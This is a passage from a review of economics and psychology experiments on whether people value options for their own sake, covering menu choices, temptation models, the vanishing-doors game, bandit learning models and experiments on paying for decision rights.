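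However, in 14 of 112 cases, people added an amount of work to the initially empty menu after saying there was no chance they would choose it. Of the 26 people who paid for extra options, 8 did this at least once. Three of the 26 paid for alternatives even though they said they were certain what they would do. These people are like the diner who will definitely order A but pays to have B on the menu.

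However, they may not value options intrinsically. The stated probabilities concerned a choice from all ten amounts, and an option that nobody would choose from a long menu can be useful on a short one. Someone who expects to do 60 screens, or 40 on a bad day, might build the menu {50, 60} and settle for 50 on the bad day. Stated probabilities of zero are also unreliable, since 19% of people in the pilot chose an amount of work to which they had given no chance. In *Anticipating Preference Reversal*, Le Yaouanq (2015) also found substantial evidence that people fail to foresee how their own preferences will change.

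The full study is to include 1,000 people, 700 of whom will state probabilities. Coutts and Toussaert will ask anyone who claims certainty but still adds several options to explain why, which should help distinguish mistakes from a liking for options. The stakes are low because each customised menu has only a 5% chance of taking effect. Their registry entry, last updated in September 2025, lists no results.

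### Paying to remove a temptation

By contrast, the people who paid to remove options had seen no chance of choosing 100 of the 104 options they removed. If they had only feared giving in to a bad option, they should have seen some chance of choosing it.

A model that Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 2001, in *Temptation and Self-Control*, offers an explanation. Each option *d* has a value *u*(*d*), which is what it is worth to someone who faces no temptation, and a second value *v*(*d*), which measures how tempting it is. The value of a menu *M* is

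*V*(*M*) = max [*u*(*d*) + *v*(*d*)] − max *v*(*d*),

where each maximum is over the options in the menu. The person chooses the option with the highest sum of the two values. The last term makes a tempting option costly even if they turn it down.

Suppose a dieter values salad at 10 and cake at 4, with temptation values of 0 for salad and 3 for cake. The menu {salad} is worth 10, and {cake} is worth 4 + 3 − 3 = 4. With both on the menu, the dieter orders salad, because 10 + 0 is more than 4 + 3, but the menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7. The dieter would pay up to 3 to have the cake removed, even knowing they won't eat it. If the temptation value of cake rises to 8, the dieter orders cake, because 4 + 8 is more than 10, and the menu is worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as cake alone.

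Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked for both kinds of dieter among 120 participants at New York University. For 45 minutes, participants watched a number that changed every second, and they earned $2 each time they correctly reported it at one of five random prompts. The temptation was a sensational true story that someone else in the room had written. Reading it meant giving up the pay for one prompt. Before the task, participants ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, having to take it, and being free to decide during the task.

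The most common ranking, from 36% of participants, put no access first, freedom to decide second and the story last. This is how the dieter who resists cake would rank the menus. The share fell to 23% when Toussaert counted a preference only if the participant would give up money or time for it. Only 2.5% ranked freedom to decide below no access and equal to having to take the story, as someone who expected to give in would.

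Half of the participants could decide whether to read the story regardless of what they had asked for, so Toussaert could observe people facing a choice they had wanted to avoid. Of the 27 who had given the most common ranking and then had to choose, only one read the story, compared with 15 of the other 60. Resisting the story may have made people do worse on the prompts. Among those who could read it, 32% answered all five correctly, compared with 52% of those who could not. The gap was only marginally significant once Toussaert controlled for differences in what the two groups had asked for.

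Some participants in the experiment also kept an option they didn't use. About a third of participants ranked freedom to decide first, and roughly half as many would give anything up for it. One group would give something up for the freedom to decide and ranked having no access to the story second. Of the eleven people in this group who got to choose, only one read the story, and only three had guessed that someone with their ranking would read it.

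Most of the eleven would pay for a choice that they seem not to have expected to use. This looks like intrinsic option value, but there could also be an ordinary explanation. They could only guess yes or no, so someone with a 20% chance of reading the story would sensibly guess no. That person might still pay a few cents for access in case they gave in to curiosity during 45 minutes of watching a number.

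Temptation also makes payments harder to interpret. Suppose the dieter places an intrinsic value of 0.3 on having a second option. They would pay 2.7 instead of 3 to remove the cake, and an observer would conclude that they dislike options. Gul and Pesendorfer's model doesn't allow for such a person, or for anyone who is unsure of their tastes. It assumes a combined menu's value always lies between the values of its parts, which rules out a strict preference for flexibility. In the model that Coutts and Toussaert use, people can be both uncertain and tempted, so they can pay to add some options and to remove others.

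Other experiments suggest that temptation is common. In *Temptation to Consume Information*, Roy-Chowdhury (2023) found from menu choices that around half of the participants were tempted by information they did not want to see. In *Pre-commitment and Flexibility in a Time Decision Experiment*, Casari offered people both commitment and flexibility to find out why they change their plans as the time to choose approaches. Many chose commitment, which suggests that their preferences shift in ways they can foresee, since someone who only lacked information would want to keep their options open.

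A change of plan is not enough to show that someone's tastes are inconsistent. A worker who plans to do 50 screens and sometimes does 40 may just have bad days. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) consider people who state a preference in advance and again after learning something new. For a broad class of preferences, these choices rule out consistent tastes only if there is some pair of options whose ranking people *always* reverse.

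### Menus worth less than their best option

Some people dislike having options added to a menu even when the options are not obvious temptations like cake and gossip. Le Lec and Tarroux (2020), in *On Attitudes to Choice*, asked 72 people, almost all undergraduates at the University of Rennes, to put a price on half an hour of access to a website. The four websites belonged to three French television channels and the newspaper *Le Monde*. Participants priced each website alone and every possible menu of them, knowing that they would pick one website from the menu and spend the half hour on it. Those who received money instead had to sit in front of a blank screen for the same time, so that they could not leave early and buy themselves a wider choice.

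If options have only instrumental value and tastes are settled, a menu should be worth as much as the best website on it. Participants valued menus at €2.20 on average, about 45 cents, or 20%, less than they would pay for the best website alone. Measuring the best website's value in other ways gave gaps of 26 and 33 cents. The gap was largest for the menu with all four websites. About half of the participants were averse to choice on average, while 25% to 30% valued menus more than the best website on them.

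Random error in the stated prices could explain part of this gap, but it can't explain the main pattern. Suppose someone values two websites at exactly €2 each, but each price they state is equally likely to be 50 cents too high or too low. The higher of the two prices will be €2.50 three times out of four and €1.50 otherwise, which averages €2.25. If they price the menu at €2 on average, they will seem to value it 25 cents less than the better website, as if they were averse to choice. This error is largest when the websites are close in value, because it is then easy to mistake which is better. But Le Lec and Tarroux found a gap of around 80 cents when the other websites were much worse than the best one, and close to zero when they were nearly as good.

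Anticipated regret doesn't explain it either, at least in the usual model, where people regret more when the runner-up is better. Temptation doesn't explain it, since even the highbrow channel Arte lowered the value of a menu. Le Lec and Tarroux suggest that people may fear making a bad choice later, or may price a menu by roughly averaging its options. That fear would have been largely unfounded, since in all 16 cases where someone went on to choose from a menu with more than one website, they picked the one they had valued most.

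If people price a menu by averaging the values of its options, we can learn little from their prices about how much they like having options. Someone who values A at 10 and B at 4, and gives the better option two-thirds of the weight, will price {A, B} at 8 and {A} alone at 10. They will seem willing to pay 2 to keep B off the menu, even if they would enjoy choosing between the two when the time came.

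Choice aversion differs from choice overload, in which having many options leads people to choose less well, put off choosing or be less satisfied. Most studies of overload examine people who are already facing the options, while Le Lec and Tarroux asked for prices beforehand and used at most four familiar websites. They describe the robustness of choice overload as still disputed, citing reviews by Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010) and Chernev and colleagues (2015). In *How choice proliferation affects revealed preferences*, Le Lec, Lumeau and Tarroux (2022) found that people chose familiar items more often when there were more options. This is a problem for methods that measure tastes by how often people choose each option, such as Ahn and Sarver's, because a person may not choose a less familiar option from a long menu even if they would have chosen it from a short one.

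### Different menus, different answers

The four experiments found very different attitudes to larger menus:

| Experiment | What the larger menu added | Preferred more options | Preferred fewer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and McNeill | A second pay target | 35% | 6% |
| Toussaert | Access to a story during a dull task | 34% | 45% |
| Coutts and Toussaert, pilot | Other amounts of work | 45% | 36% |
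| Le Lec and Tarroux | Other websites | 25–30% | 50% |

The rows use different criteria, so small differences between them mean little. The shares for Toussaert come from rankings participants made before anyone had to pay, and those who preferred fewer options wanted the story to be unavailable. In the Coutts and Toussaert pilot, the same person can count in both columns.

The larger differences probably reflect how useful or troublesome the extra options were. A second pay target lets a tired worker earn something, and few people would be tempted by it and later regret it. A second website is worth little to someone who already knows which one they prefer and will use it within the hour. Le Lec and Tarroux acknowledge that their design made a preference for flexibility unlikely, and that a longer delay between picking a menu and choosing from it might have produced one.

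Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2022), in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, found that the same people sought flexibility with some menus and avoided choice with others. Their attitude depended on how they ranked the particular options. The researchers had expected it to depend especially on whether people could compare the options at all, and on when they became able to. A person who pays for a second pay target and refuses a second website may therefore be consistent, and neither choice on its own measures how much they like having options in general.

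## Experiments in which unused options disappear

In the menu experiments, people chose a set of options once, and the set didn't shrink if they ignored some of them. Outside the laboratory, many options disappear if people neglect them. For example, a student who stops taking poetry classes will eventually be unable to finish a poetry degree. Shin and Ariely built a computer game to test whether people put more effort into an option when it would disappear if neglected, and whether they do so because they like having options or because they dislike losing them.

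### The door game

A player sees three doors on a screen, each leading to a room. Clicking a door opens it, and each click inside the room pays a few cents, drawn at random from that room's range of payoffs. The player has 100 clicks. They can move to another room at any time, but the click on the new door pays nothing, so each switch costs the player one click's earnings.

For some players, all three doors stayed available. For the others, every click shrank the two doors they weren't using by a fifteenth of full width. Clicking on a shrinking door restored it to full size, but a door that went 15 clicks without a visit disappeared permanently.

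In the first experiment, with 157 people, every room paid 3¢ a click on average, and the rooms differed only in how much the payoffs varied. The best strategy was to pick any room and stay there, but players didn't know this at the start. Those with permanent doors switched rooms 7.47 times on average and gave up 8% of what they could have earned, while those with vanishing doors switched 16.70 times and gave up 14%. Moving to the next door at every seventh click keeps all three open for the whole game with 14 switches, so players with vanishing doors switched more on average than they needed to keep every door open. The stakes were small, as the nine extra switches cost a player about 28¢.

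Players with permanent doors switched most during their first ten clicks, as expected if they were trying out the rooms. Players with vanishing doors switched most during the second ten, when doors first came close to disappearing. Some of the gap between the groups remained in the final ten clicks, when players with vanishing doors switched 1.27 times, compared with 0.75 for the other group, even though almost no time was left to profit from a better room.

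Shin and Ariely accept that the lost earnings in this experiment don't show that anyone behaved irrationally. Players had to visit the rooms to learn what each one paid, so anyone still comparing them had an instrumental reason to stop them from vanishing.

### Information and fees

If players were only gathering information, then having it beforehand should reduce the effect of vanishing doors. In the second experiment, 105 people had 50 clicks each, in rooms that paid 6¢ on average. Some began with no information, and others first made 50 unpaid practice clicks. The rest saw a graph of the three payoff distributions and learned that the averages were identical, but not which room had which distribution. Information made people switch somewhat less overall, but Shin and Ariely found no significant change in the effect of vanishing doors.

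The players who saw the graph matter most, because anyone who believed it knew that changing rooms would not raise their average earnings. But they might still have been looking for the room with the steadiest payoffs or the one with the occasional large prize. Each combination of door type and information also had only about 17 people, too few to rule out a moderate reduction in the effect.

Shin and Ariely counted how often people went to another room, clicked once and came straight back, because such switching is hard to justify as learning. It uses three clicks to see one more payoff. Players did this an average of 0.36 times with vanishing doors and 0.07 times with permanent ones. The difference is statistically significant, but an average of 0.36 means that at least 64% of the players with vanishing doors never did it. On a broader measure, players last visited the room they abandoned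 first at about click 27 with vanishing doors and click 10 with permanent ones.

Shin and Ariely also found that players were four times as likely to give up first on a room they had clicked in less. They take this as a sign of attachment, since a person who cared only about information should be more willing to drop the room they know best. But a simpler explanation is that a player who gets a few poor payoffs in a room will click there less and abandon it sooner, without being attached to the other two.

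The third experiment tested whether players might have switched so often because they overlooked the clicks they lost, which are less obvious than lost money. In it, 86 people practised for 100 clicks before playing for money, and some paid a 3¢ fee, shown on the screen, for each switch. Players with vanishing doors switched 13.26 times on average, compared with 5.36 times for those with permanent doors. The fee lowered average switching from 10.8 to 6.65, a difference just short of statistical significance, and did not detectably change the effect of vanishing doors.

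The fee may have been a weaker test than Shin and Ariely suggest. They write that it doubled the cost of a switch, which would be true if a click earned 3¢, as in the first experiment. But they list an average payoff of 10¢ for this experiment, so the fee would have raised the cost by only 30%.

### Doors that players could reopen

The fourth experiment was designed to separate a desire for flexibility from option-loss aversion. It had 91 players, and the three rooms now paid 2.5¢, 3¢ and 3.5¢ on average. As before, one group played with permanent doors and another with vanishing doors. In three more groups, a vanished door left a small box on the screen, and clicking the box brought the door back and put the player in the room. Reopening a door was free for one of these groups, cost 6¢ for another and cost 30¢ for the third.

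When reopening is free, clicking the box does everything that clicking the door would have done. The player never loses access to a room, so they have no reason to visit one just to save it. Instrumental option value therefore predicts no more switching than with permanent doors. Intrinsic option value predicts the same, because the player can always choose from the same three rooms. But someone who dislikes seeing options disappear might still try to prevent it.

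| Doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| Permanent | 6.06 |
| Vanishing, cannot be reopened | 12.76 |
| Vanishing, reopened free | 10.38 |
| Vanishing, reopened for 6¢ | 13.00 |
| Vanishing, reopened for 30¢ | 12.12 |

People who could reopen doors for free switched significantly more than people whose doors never disappeared, and not significantly less than people whose doors disappeared for good. Shin and Ariely conclude that players were mainly avoiding the pain of losing a door, not enjoying the freedom to choose between them, though they describe this evidence as initial.

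The caution is justified because the groups were small. The reported statistics imply 16 or 17 people in each of the groups with permanent and irreversibly vanishing doors, and about 26 in the group with free reopening. They also imply a 95% confidence interval for each difference, roughly the range of true values that would fit the data. Players with free reopening made 4.3 more switches than those with permanent doors, with an interval from 0.8 to 7.8 more. They made 2.4 fewer switches than those whose doors vanished for good, with an interval from 4.3 more to 9.1 fewer.

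The total effect of vanishing doors was 6.7 switches. On these averages, free reopening removed about a third of that effect, though the true share could be anywhere from none to most. This is fairly good evidence that players wanted something besides access to the rooms, but it gives little reason to think access didn't matter to them.

The groups that paid to reopen doors add little evidence. A fee of 30¢ is about ten clicks' earnings, so a player who might want a room again has a financial reason to keep its door open. Shin and Ariely combine all three reopening groups in one of their comparisons with permanent doors, but only the free group separates this motive from valuing open options for their own sake. They also argue that people weighing costs and benefits would have switched more as the fee rose. There was no clear trend, but with groups this small, that could easily be chance.

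Even the free group's behaviour has other possible explanations. Some players may not have understood or trusted the box until they had used it. A shrinking door might also prompt players to click, although Shin and Ariely varied how conspicuous the disappearance was in a separate experiment and saw no effect on behaviour. No group began with a closed door that they could pay to open, so the game can't show whether players would have paid as readily to gain an option as to keep one.

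### What the players did not know

In the fourth experiment, players could gain by exploring. The best room paid half a cent more per click than the average room, or 45¢ over 90 clicks, enough to cover the cost of about 15 switches. But the better room was hard to identify. After ten clicks in each of two neighbouring rooms, a player would still have seen a higher average payoff in the worse one about one time in six. It made sense for players to keep both doors open while they were unsure.

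If that is why people save doors, they should let doors vanish more readily when the differences between them are clear. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, tested this with nine doors and 300 clicks. In one version, every door gave 3 points a click on average. In the other, three doors gave 1, three gave 3 and three gave 5. Keeping all nine doors from vanishing would take about nine of every fifteen clicks, so Ejova and colleagues expected people to abandon some of them more easily than in the game with three doors.

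The number of doors by itself made little difference. When the doors were equally good, people typically kept four to six of them open until the end and still switched about four times in the last ten clicks. When the doors differed in value, people kept one to three open and mostly let the bad ones disappear. Ejova and colleagues conclude that people have trouble giving up options mainly when the options are hard to tell apart.

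Each version had only eight people with permanent doors and eight with vanishing ones, and individuals varied a great deal. Of the eight with permanent and equally good doors, six soon settled in one room and two kept exploring almost to the end. Still, instrumental option value predicts the overall pattern, because a door that clearly leads to a worse room isn't worth saving. Option-loss aversion could also produce it, if losing a bad option hurts less than losing a good one.

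In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) changed people's expectations about the payoffs instead of the payoffs themselves. Their 63 students visited three imaginary casinos, each with three rooms and one slot machine per room, and had a budget of 100 tokens in each casino. The researchers told them that in one casino the machines paid less the longer a player stayed in the room, in another they paid more, and in the third they stayed the same. They also said that changing rooms would reset a machine. In fact the payoffs didn't depend on how long anyone stayed.

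In the supposedly stable casino, students switched 8.9 times when neglected rooms could close and 5.5 times when they could not. The gap was much larger in the casino where they expected payoffs to fall. Keeping other rooms open is sensible there, because someone whose machine is paying less and less will soon need another. Neth and colleagues therefore argue that keeping options open, though apparently irrational, may be well adapted to a world in which resources run out.

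The casino with supposedly rising payoffs is harder to reconcile with that account. A player there should stay put and let the other rooms close, because leaving throws away their progress. Yet the threat of closure increased switching about as much as in the stable casino. Neth and colleagues suggest that students may have doubted the instructions or noticed that payoffs weren't rising. They add that a general habit of keeping something in reserve could be reasonable, because in real life people can rarely be sure that an option will stay good. They leave open whether option-loss aversion or a desire for flexibility also plays a part. The study can't separate those two motives because no one could reopen a closed room.

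The extra switching did not help students find the better machines. Their average payoff per play was about the same whether or not rooms could close, so switching mostly reduced their total. They may still have switched for instrumental reasons, as people do when they buy insurance that never pays out.

Experience outside the laboratory may affect how people play. Bonney, Plouffe and Brady (2016), in *Investigations of sales representatives' valuation of options*, ran three experiments modelled on the door game. Salespeople valued keeping options available more than other people did, especially if they thought in a rule-bound way or worked for incentive pay. Salespeople may lose neglected customers to competitors, so keeping options open could be a habit that is useful at work but counterproductive in the game. Alternatively, people who hate to lose options may be more likely to go into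 sales.

A dislike of losing options can also make people explore less. *Maximization and Search for Alternatives in Decision Situations* (Patalano, Weizenbaum and colleagues, 2015) studied maximizers, people who try to find the best option instead of settling for one that is good enough. Maximizers collected more alternatives than others before deciding in an ordinary search task, but searched less than others when searching could make them lose the options they already had. In the door game, players must visit a room to keep it, so the same concern leads to more switching. Counting switches can therefore measure option-loss aversion only in a game with that rule.

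### People compared with a learning model

To find out how much of people's switching comes from learning, researchers can compare people's choices with those of a model that learns from payoffs but places no value on keeping options open. They call games like these multi-armed bandits, after slot machines, and a bandit is restless if its payoffs drift over time. *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task* (Navarro, Tran and Baz, 2018) used a model that combines a Kalman filter, which estimates what each option pays, with Thompson sampling, which uses those estimates to choose.

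For each option, the Kalman filter stores an estimate *m* of the average payoff and a variance *v*, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Let *s*² be the variance of individual payoffs around their average. After a payoff *r*, the filter updates both numbers:

*k* = *v* / (*v* + *s*²)

new *m* = *m* + *k*(*r* − *m*)

new *v* = (1 − *k*)*v*

The number *k* determines how far the estimate moves towards the latest payoff. Suppose the estimate is 50 points and both variances are 100. Then *k* is ½, and a payoff of 70 raises the estimate to 60 and halves its variance to 50. If payoffs can drift, old information becomes a poorer guide to what an option pays now, so the filter also adds a fixed amount to every option's variance after each click. If that amount is 5, the variance of an option left unvisited for ten clicks rises from 50 back to 100.

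Thompson sampling uses these estimates to choose by drawing one random number for each option from a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *v*, then picking the option with the highest draw. Suppose room A has an estimate of 60 and room B an estimate of 50, each with a standard deviation of 5. The model picks B about 8% of the time. If B then goes unvisited until its standard deviation reaches 15, the model picks it about 26% of the time. The model therefore sometimes returns to neglected rooms only because its estimates of them have become less certain.

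Navarro and colleagues ran two experiments in which payoffs were stable for some players and drifted for others. The learning model matched human behaviour very well in the standard restless task, where options were permanent, but people departed from it systematically when neglected options could vanish. Ordinary learning, as this model describes it, therefore doesn't fully explain how people behave when they could lose options. Navarro and colleagues treat the remaining difference as a sign of loss aversion and discuss several theories of where it might come from.

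Foresight may explain why people depart from Thompson sampling, which doesn't plan ahead. Suppose a player's room pays 3¢ a click, 40 clicks remain, and there is a one-in-five chance that the room is about to start paying 2¢ less. If that happens, moving to another room that still pays 3¢ would save 80¢, less 3¢ for the switch, so having that room in reserve is worth about 15¢. A player who thinks ahead will spend 6¢ on two switches to visit the room if its door is about to vanish, but has no need to if the door is permanent. Thompson sampling gives the same chance of a visit in both cases, because it uses only the estimates and their variances. A person can therefore depart from the model just by recognising instrumental option value.

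People may also expect more change than there is. In *Why so gloomy?*, Guo models bandit players as assuming that reward rates change even when they are stable. That assumption would make a spare room seem more valuable. However, it should also make people check neglected rooms more often when doors are permanent, and the model already fits their behaviour well in that case. Overestimating change is therefore a more plausible explanation if people also plan ahead.

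A general response to threats could also explain the switching. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2016), in *How the threat of losses makes people explore more*, analysed a large collection of decisions from experience and found that most people explore more when they might lose money than when they might gain it. They probably follow a simple rule of staying after a good result and moving after a bad one. But that rule depends on the last payoff, not on whether a door is shrinking, so on its own it predicts the same amount of switching with permanent and vanishing doors.

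None of this later work settles why people depart from the learning model. A model that plans ahead would be a fairer comparison, though the best plan is hard to compute when payoffs drift. Free reopening avoids this problem because even a far-sighted player has no reason to visit a room early, however much they expect payoffs to change. But Shin and Ariely's comparison between free reopening and permanent doors involved only about 42 people.

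## Experiments in which choosing brings no material gain

Players in the door game had to find out what each room paid, so they had a practical reason to keep the doors open. Other experimenters have tried to remove every practical reason for wanting a choice. Some calculate the choice's monetary value and subtract it, and others offer options that a person values equally. Most of these experiments measure choice autonomy.

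### Putting a price on control

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) used subtraction to measure that value in a game between a principal and an agent. Whoever holds the decision right picks one of two versions of a project and decides how much effort to put into it. Effort costs points and sets the percentage chance that the project succeeds. The principal holds the right at first and can pass it to the agent, but the agent will usually pick the version that pays the agent more.

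The agent secretly chooses an effort level in advance. The principal then names the lowest effort at which they would delegate, and the agent gets the right to decide if their chosen effort is at least that high. The principal does best to name the level at which keeping the right and delegating it seem equally good to them. If they name a lower level, they might have to delegate when they would rather keep control, and if they name a higher one, they might keep control when they would rather delegate.

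In one version of the game, the principal earns 220 points from a successful project if they chose it, 190 if the agent did, and 100 if the project fails. An effort of 60 gives a 60% chance of success and costs 36 points. A principal who keeps the right to choose and makes that effort earns an average of 0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136 points. Delegating to an agent who makes an effort of 40 earns the principal the same average, 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136. Someone who cares only about average earnings should therefore delegate to any agent who offers at least 40. A principal who insists on 60 would average 154 points by delegating at that level, 18 more than by keeping control, so they must value control at 18 points.

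Real principals may also dislike risk or care what the agent earns. To account for this, Bartling and colleagues turned each principal's decisions in each of ten versions of the game into two lotteries, one with the payoffs from keeping control and one with the payoffs from delegating to an agent who just met the minimum. The principals then stated how much certain money they would accept in place of each of the 20 lotteries, without being told that the lotteries came from their own decisions. If a principal was indifferent between keeping control and delegating in the game but valued the delegation lottery more, the difference must be the value they placed on control itself.

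According to the 2013 working-paper version, the 69 principals priced the delegation lotteries 16.7% higher on average. The difference was positive for 83% of them and negative for 16%. It appeared in all ten versions and roughly doubled when the payoffs doubled, so the value of control seems to grow with the stakes instead of becoming negligible in larger decisions. But the difference was only 7.1% when Bartling and colleagues compared the lotteries' average payoffs instead of the principals' stated prices.

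The principals held the right from the start, so they may have been reluctant to lose it, much as some players hated to lose a door. Bartling and colleagues tested this by measuring how strongly the principals avoided gambles with possible losses, and found no relation to the value they placed on control. This test is weak, because someone can dislike giving up control without being unusually afraid of losing money. The researchers had better evidence against the idea that the principals thought they could influence chance, since 91% would pay nothing to roll the dice for their own payoffs.

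The decision right in this game also involves more than choosing between options, because its holder affects another person's pay and does the work that makes the project succeed. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, tested three possible motives in France and Japan: the desire for independence from others, for power and for self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, but self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect. People may therefore value control even when they don't want to direct anyone else.

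### Two equally good lotteries

Freundt and colleagues studied a simpler choice that involved no project or effort. They looked for two lotteries that a participant valued equally, then asked how much the participant would pay to choose between them.

Lottery A gave a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600 points, an average of 1,350. Lottery B paid either 600 points or a larger prize, with equal odds. Participants chose between A and B ten times, and B's larger prize changed each time. Someone who cares only about the average would switch from A to B when that prize reaches 2,100 points, while someone who dislikes risk would need a larger prize. After most answers, a computer program picked the next prize to reveal as much as possible about the person's switching point and how consistently they answered. For a perfectly consistent participant, the program could locate the switching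 point to within 10 points, worth less than a penny.

In the second step, participants saw A alongside the version of B that they seemed to value equally. One of the two lotteries would determine their pay. In ten more questions, they could choose the lottery themselves at a stated price or let an anonymous participant choose for them. The prices went up to 600 points, and some were negative, so participants received a bonus for choosing. The anonymous participant earned the same amount whichever lottery they picked. A person who cares only about the lotteries should delegate whenever choosing costs anything and choose whenever it brings a bonus.

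Freundt and colleagues ran this experiment online with 1,422 people and repeated it with students in a laboratory. In another version, a coin toss replaced the other participant.

| Participants | Number | Would pay to choose | Zero | Would pay not to choose | Mean payment to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, another person as delegate | 1,422 | 53.8% | 19.1% | 27.1% | 67 points |
| Most consistent of these | 696 | 54.7% | 23.4% | 21.8% | 76 points |
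| Students, another person as delegate | 123 | 45.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% | 43 points |
| Online, coin as delegate | 195 | 46.7% | 22.1% | 31.3% | 33 points |

The mean of 67 points, or 5.0% of lottery A's expected value, combines two groups with opposite preferences. People who would pay to choose offered 184 points on average, or 14% of the expected value, while people who would pay not to choose offered 119 points, or 9%. The median participant valued choosing at only 12 points, much less than the mean.

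The online amounts were tiny, with 67 points worth less than 7 pence. Points were worth more in the laboratory, where the results were similar, although the median student would pay nothing either way.

### Checking for leftover gain

If the first step's estimate of a person's switching point is slightly off, they will prefer one of the two lotteries and can gain by choosing it. Suppose someone cares only about average payoffs and the prize in B is 25 points too high, the median error the researchers estimated. B then pays 12.5 points more than A on average. If the delegate is equally likely to pick either lottery, the person gains about 6 points on average by choosing B themselves. An error of this size could explain much of a 12-point payment, but very little of a 184-point one.

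Freundt and colleagues made a fuller calculation for each participant, because ten answers leave some doubt about how much a person dislikes risk. For each plausible attitude to risk, they calculated the difference in value between the two lotteries, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to the attitudes that best fitted the answers. This probably overstates the gain from choosing, because it counts the whole difference, as if the delegate would always pick the worse lottery. Even so, among people whose answers were at least moderately consistent, the leftover gain averaged about 1% of lottery A's value, significantly less than the value they placed on choosing. Leftover gain is therefore unlikely to explain the average payment, though it may account for some of the smallest payments.

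The choices of the 743 people who had to pick a lottery themselves provide another check. If the program had often set the prize in B too high, people with a larger prize in B should have been more likely to choose B, but they weren't. The overall split, 49.3% for A and 50.7% for B, is weaker evidence. It doesn't show that anyone was indifferent, because half of them could have preferred A and the other half B.

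The uncertainty model seems unlikely to explain why participants paid to choose. They had no time limit, so if they were unsure which lottery they wanted, they could think for as long as they liked before deciding whether to delegate. They also had little reason to expect their tastes to change between two questions about the same lotteries a few minutes apart.

### A coin instead of a person

The average payment fell by half when a coin replaced the other participant. Among the 97 most consistent people in the coin version, the average was 15 points and no longer significantly different from zero. So people seem to have paid partly to stop another person from deciding for them.

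This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that independence from others had no significant effect. Meemann (2023), in *On the economic value of decision rights*, suggests that the effect may depend on what is at stake. Meemann also asked people to pay for a choice between lotteries they valued equally, and varied whether chance or another person would otherwise decide. People paid more when the stakes and risks were higher. They mainly seemed to want to determine their own outcomes, and wanting to keep others from interfering mattered only when people could lose money.

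Attitudes to randomisation could also explain why some people pay to choose. Suppose a person values A and B equally when the prize in B is 2,100 points, and then lets a coin decide between them. They face a 37.5% chance of 600 points, a 37.5% chance of 1,600 and a 25% chance of 2,100. Under expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, this mixture must be exactly as good as A or B alone. Under other theories, a person can dislike the mixture, and would then pay to avoid the coin even if they didn't care who makes the choice.

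People who like randomisation would instead pay to delegate. In the main experiment, 27% paid to delegate, close to the 29% who paid to randomise in a 2017 experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva. Moderately consistent participants were also more likely to pay to delegate than the most consistent ones (34% against 22%). People who enjoy randomising might switch between lotteries they value almost equally, which would make them appear moderately consistent.

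An aversion to randomisation could explain the 33 points that people paid to avoid the coin. It less naturally explains the other 34 points that they paid to avoid a human delegate, whose choice is no more random than a coin toss. The comparison is imperfect because participants knew the coin's odds but could only guess what another person would do. Freundt and colleagues conclude that they cannot determine from their experiment how much each motive contributes.

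An experiment could separate a dislike of randomisation from a desire to choose by removing the participant's choice. The computer would either assign lottery A or toss a coin between A and B, and participants would say how much they would pay to be assigned A rather than have the coin tossed. Someone who dislikes randomisation would pay, but someone who only wants to choose for themselves would not, because they don't get to choose in either case.

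### Taking an option picked in advance

Grüner and Rohde (2022), in *The Value of Choice*, studied whether people would accept a ready-made option to avoid a further choice. The 3,984 participants belonged to a long-running German survey panel recruited from a random sample of the population. Most saw three coin-toss lotteries, which paid €9 or €11, €7 or €14, and €5 or €17. The researchers paid out the chosen lottery to 750 participants drawn at random.

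Some participants chose from a list of all three lotteries. Others first chose between a single preselected lottery and the other two as a pair, and those who took the pair then chose one lottery from it. Both groups could get any of the three, so a person who cared only about the payoffs would end up with the same lottery either way. But 38% of the second group took the lottery that stood alone, compared with 24% of the first group who took the lottery listed first.

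From these shares, Grüner and Rohde estimated that the average person valued a lottery 1.2% more (about 10 cents) when it stood alone, but that about 41% of participants liked having the further choice. The second choice took a median of 12 seconds, and saving that time would be worth 10 cents to someone who valued an hour at €30. Impatience could therefore explain part of the result, although the result changed little when the researchers excluded the fastest quarter of participants.

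Careless answers could also explain part of the result. A person who clicks at random takes the single lottery half the time when the alternative is a pair, but takes the first of three lotteries only a third of the time. If a third of the participants clicked at random, the share would rise by 5 to 6 percentage points, compared with the 14 that Grüner and Rohde found. Another test suggests that many people chose carelessly. Some participants chose directly from four lotteries, including one that paid €9 or €14, and 39% of them still took either the €9 or €11 lottery or the €7 or €14 lottery.

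These results need not conflict with those of Freundt and colleagues. Someone who takes the preselected lottery has seen and accepted it, while someone who delegates doesn't know which lottery they will get. So a person could be happy to skip an unnecessary step and still resent a stranger choosing for them. The German study also lacked an indifference set. Participants generally preferred some of the lotteries to others, so its estimate depends on assumptions about how risk attitudes vary in the population.

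Neither study found much connection between what people did and what they said about independence. In the German survey, people who considered it very important to work independently were about as likely as others to take the preselected lottery. Freundt and colleagues found no significant relationship between payments and any of five established questionnaire measures, including people's sense of control over their lives and their desire for control. Most of these scales measure how much control people think they have rather than how much they would pay for more.

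### Pigeons, brains and slot machines

The psychologist Charles Catania studied free choice in pigeons in the 1970s. The birds could peck to enter either a situation in which several lit keys would produce food or one in which only one would. The keys produced food on the same schedule, so extra keys brought no extra food, but the pigeons modestly preferred having several.

Even when the amounts of food are equal, a bird with several keys has the advantage that it can use whichever is most convenient at the time. Catania also suggested that evolution could have produced the preference, because an animal with two sources of food is safer if a competitor takes one. Because having choices helped its ancestors, a pigeon could then seek out choices that bring it nothing in the experiment. The preference would be intrinsic for the bird even though its origin is instrumental.

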